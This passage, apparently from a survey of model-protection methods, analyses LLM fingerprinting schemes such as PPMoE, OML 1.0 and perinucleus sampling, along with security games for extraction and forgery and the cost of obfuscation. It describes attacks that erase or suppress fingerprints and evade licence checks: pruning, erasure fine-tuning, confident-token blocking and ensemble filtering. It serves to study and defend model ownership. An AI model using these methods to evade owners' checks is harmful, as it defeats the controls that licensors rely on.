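A single customer can also try to remove the fingerprint. In one of Liu, Shin and Wang's tests, the attacker fine-tuned the attention weights and routers for 300 steps, and the owner could still read at least 98% of the symbols. In another, the attacker knew how PPMoE works but not the triggers, so they guessed some and trained the routers to respond differently to them. The owner could still read all the symbols. But each step used only two texts, and someone who wanted to build a business on a stolen model might train it for much longer.

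Pruning did more damage, because PPMoE uses experts that the router seldom chooses, which are the ones an attacker can remove with the least harm to the model. Removing the least-used quarter of the experts in the marked layers changed the model's perplexity by at most 2.1%, but it reduced the share of symbols readable from the router to between 69% and 77%. Removing half of the experts reduced it to between 33% and 59%. The owner could still recover every symbol from the attention weights, which pruning doesn't change, so an owner who can obtain the leaked weights is in a much stronger position.

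More seriously, the scheme depends on keeping the original model secret. Liu, Shin and Wang state this assumption, although the five models in their experiments are all public. If an owner fingerprinted a public model, a thief could copy the original attention weights back into it and erase the mark completely, with no loss of quality. An owner who first fine-tuned those weights privately would be safer, because restoring the public ones would also undo the fine-tuning.

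The researchers also assume that the thief lacks the resources to train a surrogate on many of the model's answers. Such a surrogate would probably not inherit the fingerprint, since ordinary prompts don't contain the triggers.

### After a leak

A fingerprint doesn't stop a leaked copy from running. A model marked with PPMoE doesn't check whether its user is authorised, so it works as well for a stranger as for the customer who leaked it. Before acting against that customer, the owner must first find the copy and either query it or obtain its weights. By then, thousands of people may have downloaded it.

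A fingerprint shows whose copy leaked, but that customer may have been careless or burgled. The customer could also accuse the owner of leaking it, since the owner holds every adapter and can make an identical copy in seconds. A dated record of each delivery wouldn't settle that dispute, because the owner could have leaked a duplicate later.

The main benefit is probably deterrence. *BlackCATT* argues that colluders cannot reliably estimate their chance of being caught, even when they damage the mark considerably. That uncertainty should matter to a hospital or company that has signed a contract, but much less to a thief who has broken into the hospital's computers.

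An owner can combine a fingerprint with a gate, and the fingerprint may remain after the gate has failed. With TransLinkGuard, for example, an attacker who works out the shuffle recovers the customer's exact weights, including any fingerprint in them.

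## Fingerprints that detect use without permission

A fingerprint can also help an owner whose customer hasn't leaked the model but uses it more than they report. Cheng and colleagues (2024, revised 2025) built OML 1.0 for this purpose. OML stands for "open-access, monetizable and loyal", and in its ideal form a model would work properly only with the owner's permission. In OML 1.0, the version they consider practical now, the model works just as well without permission, but anyone who uses it that way risks losing money.

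### From the licence to the penalty

The scheme involves a host, which runs the model and sells its answers, and a platform that acts for the owner. It also needs provers, who pose as ordinary customers to check on the host.

1. The host signs a licence and puts up a deposit. The platform fine-tunes the model to give particular answers to a set of secret questions, then sends the host this copy.
2. Whenever a customer asks something, the host sends the query to the platform, which records it for billing and returns a signed permission. The host then runs the model.
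3. A prover asks the host one of the secret questions and passes the reply to the platform. If the host has a permission for that question, it has followed the rules.
4. If the host has no permission and the reply matches the secret answer, the platform concludes that the host used the model without reporting it, and takes money from the deposit. If the reply doesn't match, the platform assumes that the host used some other model.

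Cheng and colleagues call this "next-day security", because the platform punishes a breach afterwards rather than preventing it. That may be enough for unpaid fees, which the deposit can cover, but it is little use against a dangerous answer that someone has already read. They acknowledge that OML 1.0 does not achieve the "loyal" part of its name.

Showing the platform every query also gives up much of the privacy that customers gain by running a model locally. The host could instead send a digest of each query, which the platform could compare with the digests of its own secret questions.

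### How large a deposit?

Suppose a host skips the permission for a fraction α of its queries, chosen at random, and provers ask it n secret questions. The chance that it escapes detection is

(1 − α)ⁿ.

With 1,024 questions, a host that gets permission for less than 98.6% of its queries has less than a one in a million chance of escaping detection. With 8,192 questions, that threshold rises to 99.8%.

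Whether a host profits from cheating also depends on how much it owes and how much it could lose. In an invented example, a host answers a million queries a month and owes one cent for each, or $10,000. Twenty of the queries (0.002%) are secret questions, and the host loses its $5,000 deposit if the platform catches it cheating.

| Permissions skipped | Fees avoided | Chance of being caught | Expected loss of deposit | Expected gain or loss |
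|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $100 | 18% | $910 | −$810 |
| 10% | $1,000 | 88% | $4,392 | −$3,392 |
| 100% | $10,000 | 100% | $5,000 | +$5,000 |

A host that skips 1% of permissions will usually go undetected, but it loses money on average. Skipping all of them is profitable despite certain detection if the platform looks at the results only at the end of the month. If the platform acts on each result immediately, it will catch that host at the first check, after about 50,000 queries, when the host has saved only $500. The deposit therefore has to exceed what a host can gain before the platform acts.

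These figures assume that every secret question works and that the host can't tell it from an ordinary one.

### Fitting thousands of questions into a model

A prover can use each question only once, because a host that learns of it can block it from then on. The owner therefore needs many questions, and even more if hosts collude. *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (Nasery, Hayase and colleagues, 2025) found that reliably identifying a member of a group of three colluding hosts took about 500 questions per copy.

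A model can memorise thousands of random strings without much harm to its other abilities, but a host can easily filter out a question that looks like gibberish. Ordinary English questions are harder to spot, but if their answers are random words, the model has to change a great deal to learn them, and its general performance suffers after a few hundred such questions.

Nasery, Hayase and colleagues solved this by choosing answers that are unusual but sensible. Their method, perinucleus sampling, uses the beginning of a sentence as the secret question. The unmarked model ranks the possible next words by probability, and the program adds up the probabilities from the top of the list until they reach 0.8. It then picks one of the next three words at random as the answer.

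One question is "Proteins are the building blocks of life, and they play a vital role". The obvious next word is "in". If the model gave "in" a probability of 0.83, that word alone would pass the 0.8 mark, and the next three candidates might be "as", "within" and "for". The secret answer begins with "as". On average, the unmarked model gave the chosen words a probability of 0.014.

They also tried to preserve the model's abilities by mixing ordinary text into the training data and repeatedly averaging the weights with the original weights. The table shows the effect of both choices on Llama-3.1-8B with 1,024 questions. The last column shows how many secret answers the model still gave after further fine-tuning on Alpaca, a public set of instructions and responses.

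| Secret answers | Measures to preserve abilities | Score on general tests | Answers that survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | No | 43.5 | 39.8% |
| Random | Yes | 55.8 | 8.9% |
| Perinucleus | No | 58.0 | 97.1% |
| Perinucleus | Yes | 61.1 | 77% |

Perinucleus answers did better on both counts, but the owner still has to trade one against the other. The measures that preserve the model's abilities also keep its weights close to the original, so it learns the secret answers less firmly.

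With these measures, Nasery, Hayase and colleagues put 24,576 questions into the same model without significantly reducing its performance. When they inserted 8,192, more than 60% survived fine-tuning.

### Fine-tuning, prompts and merging

Even an honest host might fine-tune its copy to suit its customers, so the secret answers have to survive fine-tuning. Some loss is tolerable. If 60% of the answers survive in the invented example, the chance of catching a host that skips 10% of its permissions falls from 88% to 71%.

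Survival rates vary a good deal between tests. Cheng and colleagues inserted 1,024 English questions with random answers into Mistral-7B, and 712 (about 70%) survived fine-tuning on Alpaca, compared with the 8.9% in the table for similar questions in a Llama model. When they inserted 8,192 questions, only 1,171 (about 14%) survived.

Other researchers have tested two older schemes, Instructional Fingerprinting and Chain & Hash, with conflicting results. *KinGuard* (Xu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned three marked models with low-rank adapters on three datasets. Chain & Hash kept at most 10% of its secret answers, and Instructional Fingerprinting kept between 0% and 87.5%. But *Inhibitory Attacks on Backdoor-based Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (Fu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) found that ordinary fine-tuning removed none of the secret answers from either scheme. The results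 may differ because *KinGuard* was promoting a rival method, but differences in training could also explain the gap. *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) likewise reports that most of its own fingerprints survived fine-tuning almost perfectly.

Fine-tuning meant to erase fingerprints is more dangerous. Fu and colleagues also tested MEraser, which first trains the model on mismatched questions and answers and then repairs it with clean data. It removed 90% to 100% of the secret answers, but the attacker had to find different settings for each scheme.

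Hosts also commonly add standing instructions to each query, such as a request to answer cheerfully. Under ten such instructions, Cheng and colleagues' two Mistral models gave only 62% and 47% of their secret answers. Training them with 20 other instructions raised both figures to about 98%. The extra training didn't affect one model's score on general tests but reduced the other's from 0.55 to 0.46.

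A host can also merge its copy with another model by averaging their weights. When Nasery, Hayase and colleagues averaged their marked Llama model equally with a related one, 61% of the secret answers survived. About 10% survived when the marked model made up only a fifth of the mixture, but a host that dilutes its copy that much has probably lost much of what made the licensed model worth paying for.

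### Blocking the secret answer

If a host can stop customers from seeing a secret answer, it doesn't have to erase the answer. In September 2025, Nasery, Contente and colleagues tested this approach on ten fingerprinting schemes, including perinucleus sampling, in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* Several of the researchers had helped design OML or perinucleus sampling, so they had no obvious reason to exaggerate its weaknesses. They assumed that the host has the model's weights and knows how the scheme works, but doesn't know the secret questions and has no other model of the same quality.

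The simplest attack blocks the model's most probable first word. If the secret answer is "as", the model has to output something else. But it may still output the secret answer a few words later, so a stronger version lists the most probable first words, adds similar ones, and blocks them all for up to 16 tokens.

Blocking likely words in every reply would make the service worse for genuine customers, so the host blocks them only when the model's confidence passes a set threshold. The attack relies on memorisation, which makes a marked model unusually confident when it gives a secret answer.

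This attack suppressed every secret answer from perinucleus sampling, even when the checker accepted the answer anywhere in a 24-token reply. It reduced the model's performance on four general tests by less than 5%. The owner can't easily avoid the attack by training the answers less firmly, because the model then loses them more readily during ordinary fine-tuning.

The reported test used only 16 secret questions per model, so a few percent might still get through in practice. If 5% did, the chance of catching the host that skips 10% of its permissions would fall from 88% to under 10%, and the host's expected loss would be $477, less than the $1,000 it saves. The owner could restore the original odds by asking about 420 secret questions a month instead of 20, and a model with 24,576 of them would have enough for nearly five years. Asking more questions would not help if the attack blocked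 all of them.

An OML 1.0 host may have an even easier option, which is to run the model first and request permission only when the answer looks suspiciously confident. Customers would get the original answers, provers would find a permission for every secret question, and the host would avoid the fees on all other questions. The host would save less if more ordinary answers also looked suspicious. None of these papers tests this approach, but it uses the same signal as the blocking attack.

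Filtering the questions works only against some schemes. Three of the ten, RoFL, ProFLingo and MergePrint, use questions that an optimisation program has turned into near-gibberish. Nasery, Contente and colleagues used a small language model to measure how improbable the text was, and blocked all of these questions with almost no effect on ordinary use. Perinucleus questions are ordinary English, so this filter shouldn't catch them.

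A host with access to other models can compare their answers. Fu and colleagues ran each marked model alongside two others. At each step, their filter normally kept only words that at least two of the three models ranked among their 20 most likely, then averaged the probabilities. This suppressed every secret answer in three schemes, including one that some of the team had helped design, and the combined system did at least as well on general tests as its best member. But the host has to run three models, and a host that already has two good alternatives has less reason to use the third without permission.

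The experiments did not include perinucleus answers. These might sometimes survive, because another model could also rank a sensible word among its top 20, but averaging would still often favour the more obvious word.

In the scheme that best resisted attack by Nasery, Contente and colleagues, the owner trains the model to favour a secret set of words whenever it discusses a particular subject, such as health. The owner then looks for a statistical excess of those words rather than for fixed answers. The attack defeated this check on 65% of queries and reduced the model's performance by about 8%, but an owner could combine the evidence from many replies.

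### False accusations

A host can also lose its deposit unfairly. OML 1.0 treats one matching answer without a permission as proof of a breach. That is reasonable when the answers are random words, but perinucleus answers are plausible enough that another model might give one by chance. Suppose a host honestly uses a different model for some customers, and that model has a 2% chance of giving the secret answer to each question. Asking it twenty questions would produce at least one false match about a third of the time.

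Nasery, Hayase and colleagues recommend requiring several matches. They distinguished marked models from unmarked ones quite well with ten questions. But their test checks whether a service runs a marked model at all, while OML 1.0 also has to catch a host that cheats only occasionally. If the platform in the invented example required three matches, its chance of catching the host that skips 10% of its permissions would fall from 88% to 32%.

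Provers and the platform might also cheat. A prover who knew the secret answers could invent a reply to frame a host, so Cheng and colleagues give provers only the questions. A prover could still warn a host which questions to expect. To limit the damage, they give each prover a different set, and the scheme needs at least one honest prover with enough questions.

A dishonest platform could ask an unrelated model a question, record its reply, and then claim that this had been the secret answer. Chain & Hash prevents this by using a cryptographic hash to choose the answers, so the platform can't pick them to suit a particular model. The hash should cover the whole set of questions, because otherwise the platform could try one question after another and keep those whose answers happened to match.

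False claims are easier with fingerprints that rely on a model's natural behaviour. *FIT-Print* (Shao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this on image classifiers, using tests that treat two models as related if they respond similarly to chosen images. A dishonest developer alters some images so that any good classifier labels them correctly with high confidence, registers them with a date, and waits for a competitor to release a model. The date doesn't expose the fraud, because the developer did register first. In one test on dog photographs, an independent model was closer to the developer's model than genuine copies were on average.

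In *FIT-Print*, the developer chooses a signature, a string of −1s and 1s, and adjusts the test images until the model's outputs match it. A competitor's model counts as a copy only if it produces that signature, so resembling the developer's model is not enough. In Shao and colleagues' tests, this blocked every false claim, still identified every copied model, and never flagged an independent one. OML 1.0 also fixes the expected answers in advance, but these results come from image classifiers and don't show how often OML 1.0 would flag the wrong host.

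Language models are vulnerable to similar false claims. *SELF* (2025) describes an attack on a fingerprint called HuRef, in which specially chosen inputs made Qwen1.5-7B look closely related to Llama2-7B without changing either model. *iSeal* (2025) argues that a secret trained into a model is better evidence, provided a judge chooses the test questions. A thief could train a second secret into a stolen copy, but the owner's original would not contain it. Every version the thief could show would probably still contain the owner's secret.

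### Hosts that the owner can't check or fine

Even a perfect fingerprint is useful to OML 1.0 only if provers can query the model. They can easily query a public chatbot, but not a diagnostic model that a hospital runs only for its own doctors. The model's owner could demand access for inspections, but the hospital would know which queries came from an inspector and could request permission for only those.

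The owner also has to know who the host is and be able to take its deposit, so *Training AI to be Loyal* (Oh, Tyagi and Viswanath, 2025) describes OML 1.0 as offering only "semi-open access to the model weights". Anyone can apply for a copy, but they must sign an agreement first.

Someone who steals that copy has signed no agreement and paid no deposit, so the owner can only take the original licensee's deposit. Doing so might encourage licensees to guard their copies better, but it would also punish a licensee for being stolen from.

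## What can be proved about extraction and forgery

OML 1.0 punishes unauthorised use after it happens. Cheng and colleagues also defined what preventing it would require, and tried to establish how much of that could be proved. They wrote their definitions as two games between an owner and an attacker, a standard method in cryptography. A scheme is secure if no attacker with stated resources wins more often than a stated limit.

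### The two games

In both games the attacker receives the locked model L and can read and change all of it. They can also ask the owner to authorise up to N inputs, and they receive a genuine token and a correct answer for each. They may compute for at most t steps. The owner then draws an input x* that the attacker has not had authorised.

In the extraction game, the attacker must hand over a stand-alone model M′ before seeing x*. They win if

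dist(M′(x*), M(x*)) ≤ τ

In the forgery game, the attacker sees x* and must produce a token p* for it. They win if

dist(L(x*, p*), M(x*)) ≤ τ

Here M is the original model, dist measures how far apart two answers are, and τ is the largest loss of quality the owner allows for authorised users. For a classifier, dist could be 0 when two labels match and 1 when they differ.

A security claim therefore needs numbers. For example, an owner might claim that an attacker with 2⁸⁰ steps and 10,000 authorised inputs wins the extraction game at most 15% of the time. On CIFAR-10 the limit can't go much below 10%, because a program that labels every image "cat" would win about that often. An attacker could also ignore the lock, train a classifier on public images and win whenever the classifier agreed with M. To find out what the lock contributes, the owner has to compare the attacker's win rate with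 that of someone who never had L.

The signature wrapper described earlier fails the extraction game because the attacker can hand over the model with the check deleted. It passes the forgery game because the owner runs p* through the original L, which still has the check.

The reverse is hardly possible under these rules. If an attacker has a program F that forges tokens, they can hand over the model

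M′(x) = L(x, F(x))

which wins the extraction game as often as F wins the forgery game. A scheme could fail only the forgery game if the rules also required M′ to be fast. A forger that needed a week for each token would then count as a forger but would not make a usable model. Cheng and colleagues set no such speed limit.

### An attacker without limits

Cheng and colleagues' first theorem is that no scheme is perfectly secure against an attacker with unlimited computing power and unlimited authorised queries. If a model accepted only black-and-white pictures of nine pixels, there would be 2⁹, or 512, possible inputs. The attacker could have all of them authorised, write down the answers and use the list in place of the model. A CIFAR-10 image is 24,576 bits, so the list would have 2²⁴⁵⁷⁶ entries, but an attacker without limits could still compile it. In the proof for inputs that vary continuously,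 the attacker fits a model to more and more answers, so that the average error approaches zero.

This proof uses only the answers and ignores how the lock works. It applies just as well to a model on the owner's own server, so it doesn't reveal a weakness peculiar to gates. It also leaves open what an attacker with ordinary resources can do. (If the gate checks a digital signature, unlimited computing power is enough by itself, because the attacker can try every possible token until one verifies.)

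### Obfuscating the check

The second theorem concerns obfuscation, which rewrites a program so that it gives the same outputs but its workings are hard to read. Ideally, the rewritten program would reveal only what its holder could learn by running it. Vitalik Buterin's *Obfuscation* (2026) describes a 2001 proof that this is impossible for programs in general. Someone who holds a program's code can always do things that someone who can only query it can't, such as feeding the program its own code.

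Cryptographers therefore settled for indistinguishability obfuscation, or iO. If two programs give the same output for every input and someone obfuscates one of them with iO, an attacker with realistic computing power can't tell which one it was. The definition in *Registered Attribute-Based Encryption with Publicly Verifiable Certified Deletion, Everlasting Security, and More* (2026) also requires the two programs to be the same size.

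Cheng and colleagues apply iO to almost the same wrapper that fails without it, except that the program, C, returns useless noise instead of nothing when the token is invalid. The owner publishes the obfuscated C. Obfuscation doesn't change the outputs, so an attacker who wants a good answer for a new input still has to forge a signature. The noise has to be wrong, because if C returned "cat" for every unauthorised request, any token would win the forgery game on pictures of cats.

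For extraction, Cheng and colleagues compare C with a second program that computes the same function but has the check mixed into the model's arithmetic. An attacker who could remove the check from the obfuscated C but not from the obfuscated second program could tell the two apart, which iO rules out. They conclude that nobody can remove the check from either program.

That conclusion doesn't follow, because an attack might work well on both programs. iO guarantees only that it works about equally well on each. To rule this out, someone would have to show that at least one program with the check mixed in resists extraction, which is the original problem.

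The argument does support the weaker claim that an obfuscated wrapper can keep M safe if any program of similar size that computes the same function can. *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures* (2026) cites a proof by Goldwasser and Rothblum that an efficient iO scheme is also the best possible obfuscator. Roughly, its output reveals no more than any other such program. Designers therefore wouldn't have to work out how to mix the check into the model. Cheng and colleagues themselves call the theorem "a sufficiency anchor, not ... a practical prescription".

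### The cost of hiding a whole model

Nobody can obfuscate a neural network this way yet. Cryptographers now know how to build iO from reasonable assumptions, but Buterin puts the running time of these schemes above λ¹⁰. The security parameter λ is the logarithm of the time needed to break the scheme. It is usually 100 or 120, which makes λ¹⁰ at least 10²⁰.

*SLIP-SEC* (2025) cites an estimate for obfuscating a program that only checks whether 32 bits are all 1. Obfuscating it would take 23.5 minutes, the obfuscated program would take up 11.6 gigabytes, and each run would take 77 seconds. A language model with 8 billion weights does roughly 8 billion multiplications for every token it produces, and each multiplication is a much larger calculation than that check.

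Newer designs are faster but depend on less familiar assumptions. *Diamond iO* (Suegami, Bottazzi and Park, 2025) makes one very slow step faster by an estimated factor of at least 2¹¹⁸. That step now takes a negligible share of the running time, but the underlying encryption scheme is still so slow that the paper describes iO as "far from practical". Its security argument needs two assumptions beyond ordinary Learning with Errors, one of them new. In *Obfuscation (Part II)* (2026), Vitalik Buterin judges the design "still infeasible today", though perhaps only a few improvements away from some uses. The 2026 roadmap for PSE's *Machina iO*, a project to make obfuscation practical, aims for inputs of at least 64 bits, while one CIFAR-10 image is 384 times that length.

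Fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers, is closer to use. The owner encrypts the weights, the customer runs the model without being able to read them, and the owner decrypts the answer if the customer has a valid token. Cheng and colleagues put the slowdown at 1,000 to 100,000 times, so an answer that normally takes one second would take between about 17 minutes and 28 hours.

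The owner would also have to know what they were decrypting. A dishonest customer could disguise an encrypted weight as an answer and get it back decrypted. Cheng and colleagues treat proof that the customer ran the model correctly as optional, but without some proof of this kind the scheme would probably leak the weights it is meant to protect.

### How authorised answers teach the model

Even a perfect lock has to give correct answers to authorised users, and an attacker can train a surrogate on them. Cheng and colleagues' third theorem estimates how many answers are enough:

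N ≥ C · (d + log(1/δ)) / ε²

With that many answers to randomly drawn inputs, the surrogate's average squared error is at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. C is an unspecified constant. The pseudo-dimension, d, measures how flexible the attacker's family of models is. Straight lines on a graph have a pseudo-dimension of 2, because lines can pass above or below two points in every combination, but can't do this for any set of three.

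The proof assumes that the attacker's family includes M itself. At least one model in the family then fits all N answers perfectly, and the attacker picks a model that does. A standard result in learning theory limits how much better any model in the family can look on the sample than it really is. With high probability, the difference is at most a constant times

√((d + log(1/δ)) / N)

The chosen model has no error on the sample, so its true error can't exceed this amount. Setting the amount equal to ε and solving for N gives the theorem.

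Suppose d is 1,000, δ is 0.01 and C is 1. For a tolerated error of 0.1, the attacker needs (1,000 + 4.6)/0.01, or about 100,500 answers. Halving the error to 0.05 changes the divisor to 0.0025 and quadruples the number of answers to about 401,800. Increasing certainty by reducing δ from 0.01 to 0.001 adds only about 900 answers at an error of 0.05.

### Why this does not give a safe limit

Cheng and colleagues infer that an owner must keep N below a limit of this form. This is necessary if exceeding the limit would give an attacker enough answers, but it doesn't make the model safe. The theorem shows that a certain number of answers is enough for one method of attack, and a better method might need far fewer.

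Their own appendix gives a faster rate for classifiers that score each answer as right or wrong:

(d · log(1/ε) + log(1/δ)) / ε

With the same invented values and a constant of 1, this formula gives about 23,100 answers for an error of 0.1 and 60,000 for 0.05. Halving the error now multiplies the number of answers by about 2.6. An owner who used the other formula for such a classifier might authorise 400,000 answers and think the model safe, when 60,000 were enough.

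The constants are another difficulty, because if C could be anything from 0.1 to 100, the limit could vary by a factor of a thousand. Mathematicians can calculate constants for particular versions of the theorem, but these must hold for the worst possible model and data, so they usually greatly overstate what an attacker needs.

The overstatement is greater for large models, because d generally grows at least as fast as the number of weights. ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights. If d is also 11 million and C is 1, an attacker who accepts an error of 0.15 would need about 490 million answers. Yet in the LymphNode experiments described earlier, 50,000 answers from an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier were enough to train a surrogate with 85.24% accuracy. The two measures of error differ, but that can hardly explain a gap of nearly ten thousand times. A more likely reason is that real photographs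 are much more regular than the worst case.

Most importantly, the attacker in the proof learns only from randomly chosen authorised inputs. A real attacker can choose the most informative ones, start from a public model, and add labelled images from elsewhere that don't count towards N. They also have the locked model's weights, which play no part in the proof. Against AuthNet, an attack using the stolen weights and 1,000 labelled images restored most of the accuracy the lock had removed. Customers can also pool their answers, so a per-account limit would have to allow for how many accounts might cooperate.

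One assumption instead overstates the attacker's ability. The proof assumes that the attacker can find a model that fits every answer perfectly, which can be very hard for a large network. In practice, ordinary training often comes close enough.

### A certificate for small changes to an image

Some narrower guarantees come with usable numbers. Yang and colleagues offer one for *Authority Backdoor*, the classifier unlocked by a small pattern on the image. They added noise to its training images, which allows them to use randomised smoothing.

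A smoothed classifier makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common answer. If one class wins by a large margin, a small change to the image can't shift enough votes to alter the result. The answer stays the same for any change smaller than

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

σ is the strength of the noise, p is a lower bound on the winning class's share of the votes, and Φ⁻¹ converts that share into a number of standard deviations. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values. If σ is 0.9 and the winning class gets at least 90% of the votes, R is 0.9 × 1.28, or about 1.15.

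This holds against every possible change below that size. For a lock, it means that if the classifier gets an image wrong without the pattern, it will still get it wrong after any such change.

But the genuine pattern has to change the answer, or authorised users couldn't unlock the model. It must therefore be at least as large as R for any image that it unlocks. The certificate doesn't cover patterns that large, so it can't rule out an attack that uses a copy of the genuine pattern or a substitute of the same size.

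Even a compact pattern may be too large for the formula to cover. Suppose an attacker replaces four pixels, and each of their 12 colour values changes by 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The size of the change is 0.5 × √12, or 1.73, well above 1.15. The formula would cover this change only if the winning class got about 97% of the votes. Yang and colleagues trained the classifier to give random wrong answers to plain images, so the votes may be widely spread. If no class gets more than half, the formula gives no protection.

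The certificate also assumes that the attacker runs the smoothed classifier without changing its weights. An attacker who has stolen the model can skip the vote and run the underlying network once per image, or fine-tune it.

Yang and colleagues report accuracy under attack but no values of R. Their tests may also have been too easy, because their description suggests that they reused patterns found for the undefended classifier. The attacker's pattern reduced ResNet-50's accuracy on a set of traffic signs from 17.80% on plain images to 8.53%. A competent search against that classifier would have done better, if only by leaving the images unchanged. An attacker who knew about the noise could search for a pattern that works on average across many noisy copies.

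The noise also reduced accuracy for authorised users. On the traffic signs, ResNet-18's authorised accuracy was 62.75%, compared with 99.06% for an unlocked network. On Tiny ImageNet it was 18.52%, compared with 56.27%. The attacker's pattern gave 12.86% on Tiny ImageNet, so using a genuine credential instead raised accuracy by less than six points.

### Proofs, reductions and failed attacks

The certificate and the results about unlimited attackers and authorised answers are ordinary mathematical proofs. If they are correct, no future discovery can overturn them, but each applies only to the situation it describes.

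A reduction, the kind of argument that is backwards in ArrowCloak, proves security only if some other problem is hard. The proof that the wrapper resists forgery is a reduction. It shows that anyone who could produce a token for a new input could also forge a signature. A reduction can be correct even if the other problem turns out to be easier than expected.

This has recently happened to some problems that cryptographers rely on. Anthropic reports that one of its researchers, working with its Mythos Preview model, found an improved way to recover keys from HAWK, a proposed signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers. If a signature scheme built into a published model is weakened, the owner can't replace it with a software update, as a website could, because old copies of the model will keep accepting forged tokens.

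An assumption can be weakened without making an attack practical. In November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for structured versions of Learning with Errors. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers, estimates that breaking even the smallest current standards this way would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. Making the structured parts larger would add much less security than experts had thought, but the systems in use are not in immediate danger from this attack. Anthropic found no better attack on unstructured Learning with Errors.

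The gap between theory and practice can be even wider. In October 2026, an OpenAI model disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how long any program must take to solve certain logic puzzles. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the new algorithm tries every combination unless the puzzle has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables or clauses, which is more than any computer could store. Whether a theorem is reassuring or alarming, an owner therefore still needs an estimate of how much work it would take to attack the actual key or model.

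Most gates have neither a proof nor a reduction, only a list of attacks that failed, though such a list can be good evidence of security. In *Obfuscation (Part III)* (2026), Vitalik Buterin notes that the hash functions in everyday use have no clean reduction to a hard problem. People trust them because mathematicians spent decades attacking one design after another, and designers learned from the failures. Local mixing is a new approach to obfuscation that repeatedly replaces small parts of a program with equivalent ones. It is an attempt to repeat those decades of attack and redesign in a few years with the help of AI, which Buterin calls "a wild and risky bet".

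*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) likewise argues that confidence should come from withstanding rigorous scrutiny, not just from an absence of attacks. By that standard, the evidence for most gates is weak, because their inventors did much of the testing and often chose attacks designed for other purposes.

CIRG asks AI companies to publish what they tried, which systems resisted, and how much effort they spent on each. Designers of gates could do the same, stating how many authorised answers, labelled images and hours of computing each failed attack used. Other researchers could then see whether an attack failed because the gate was strong or because the attacker gave up early.
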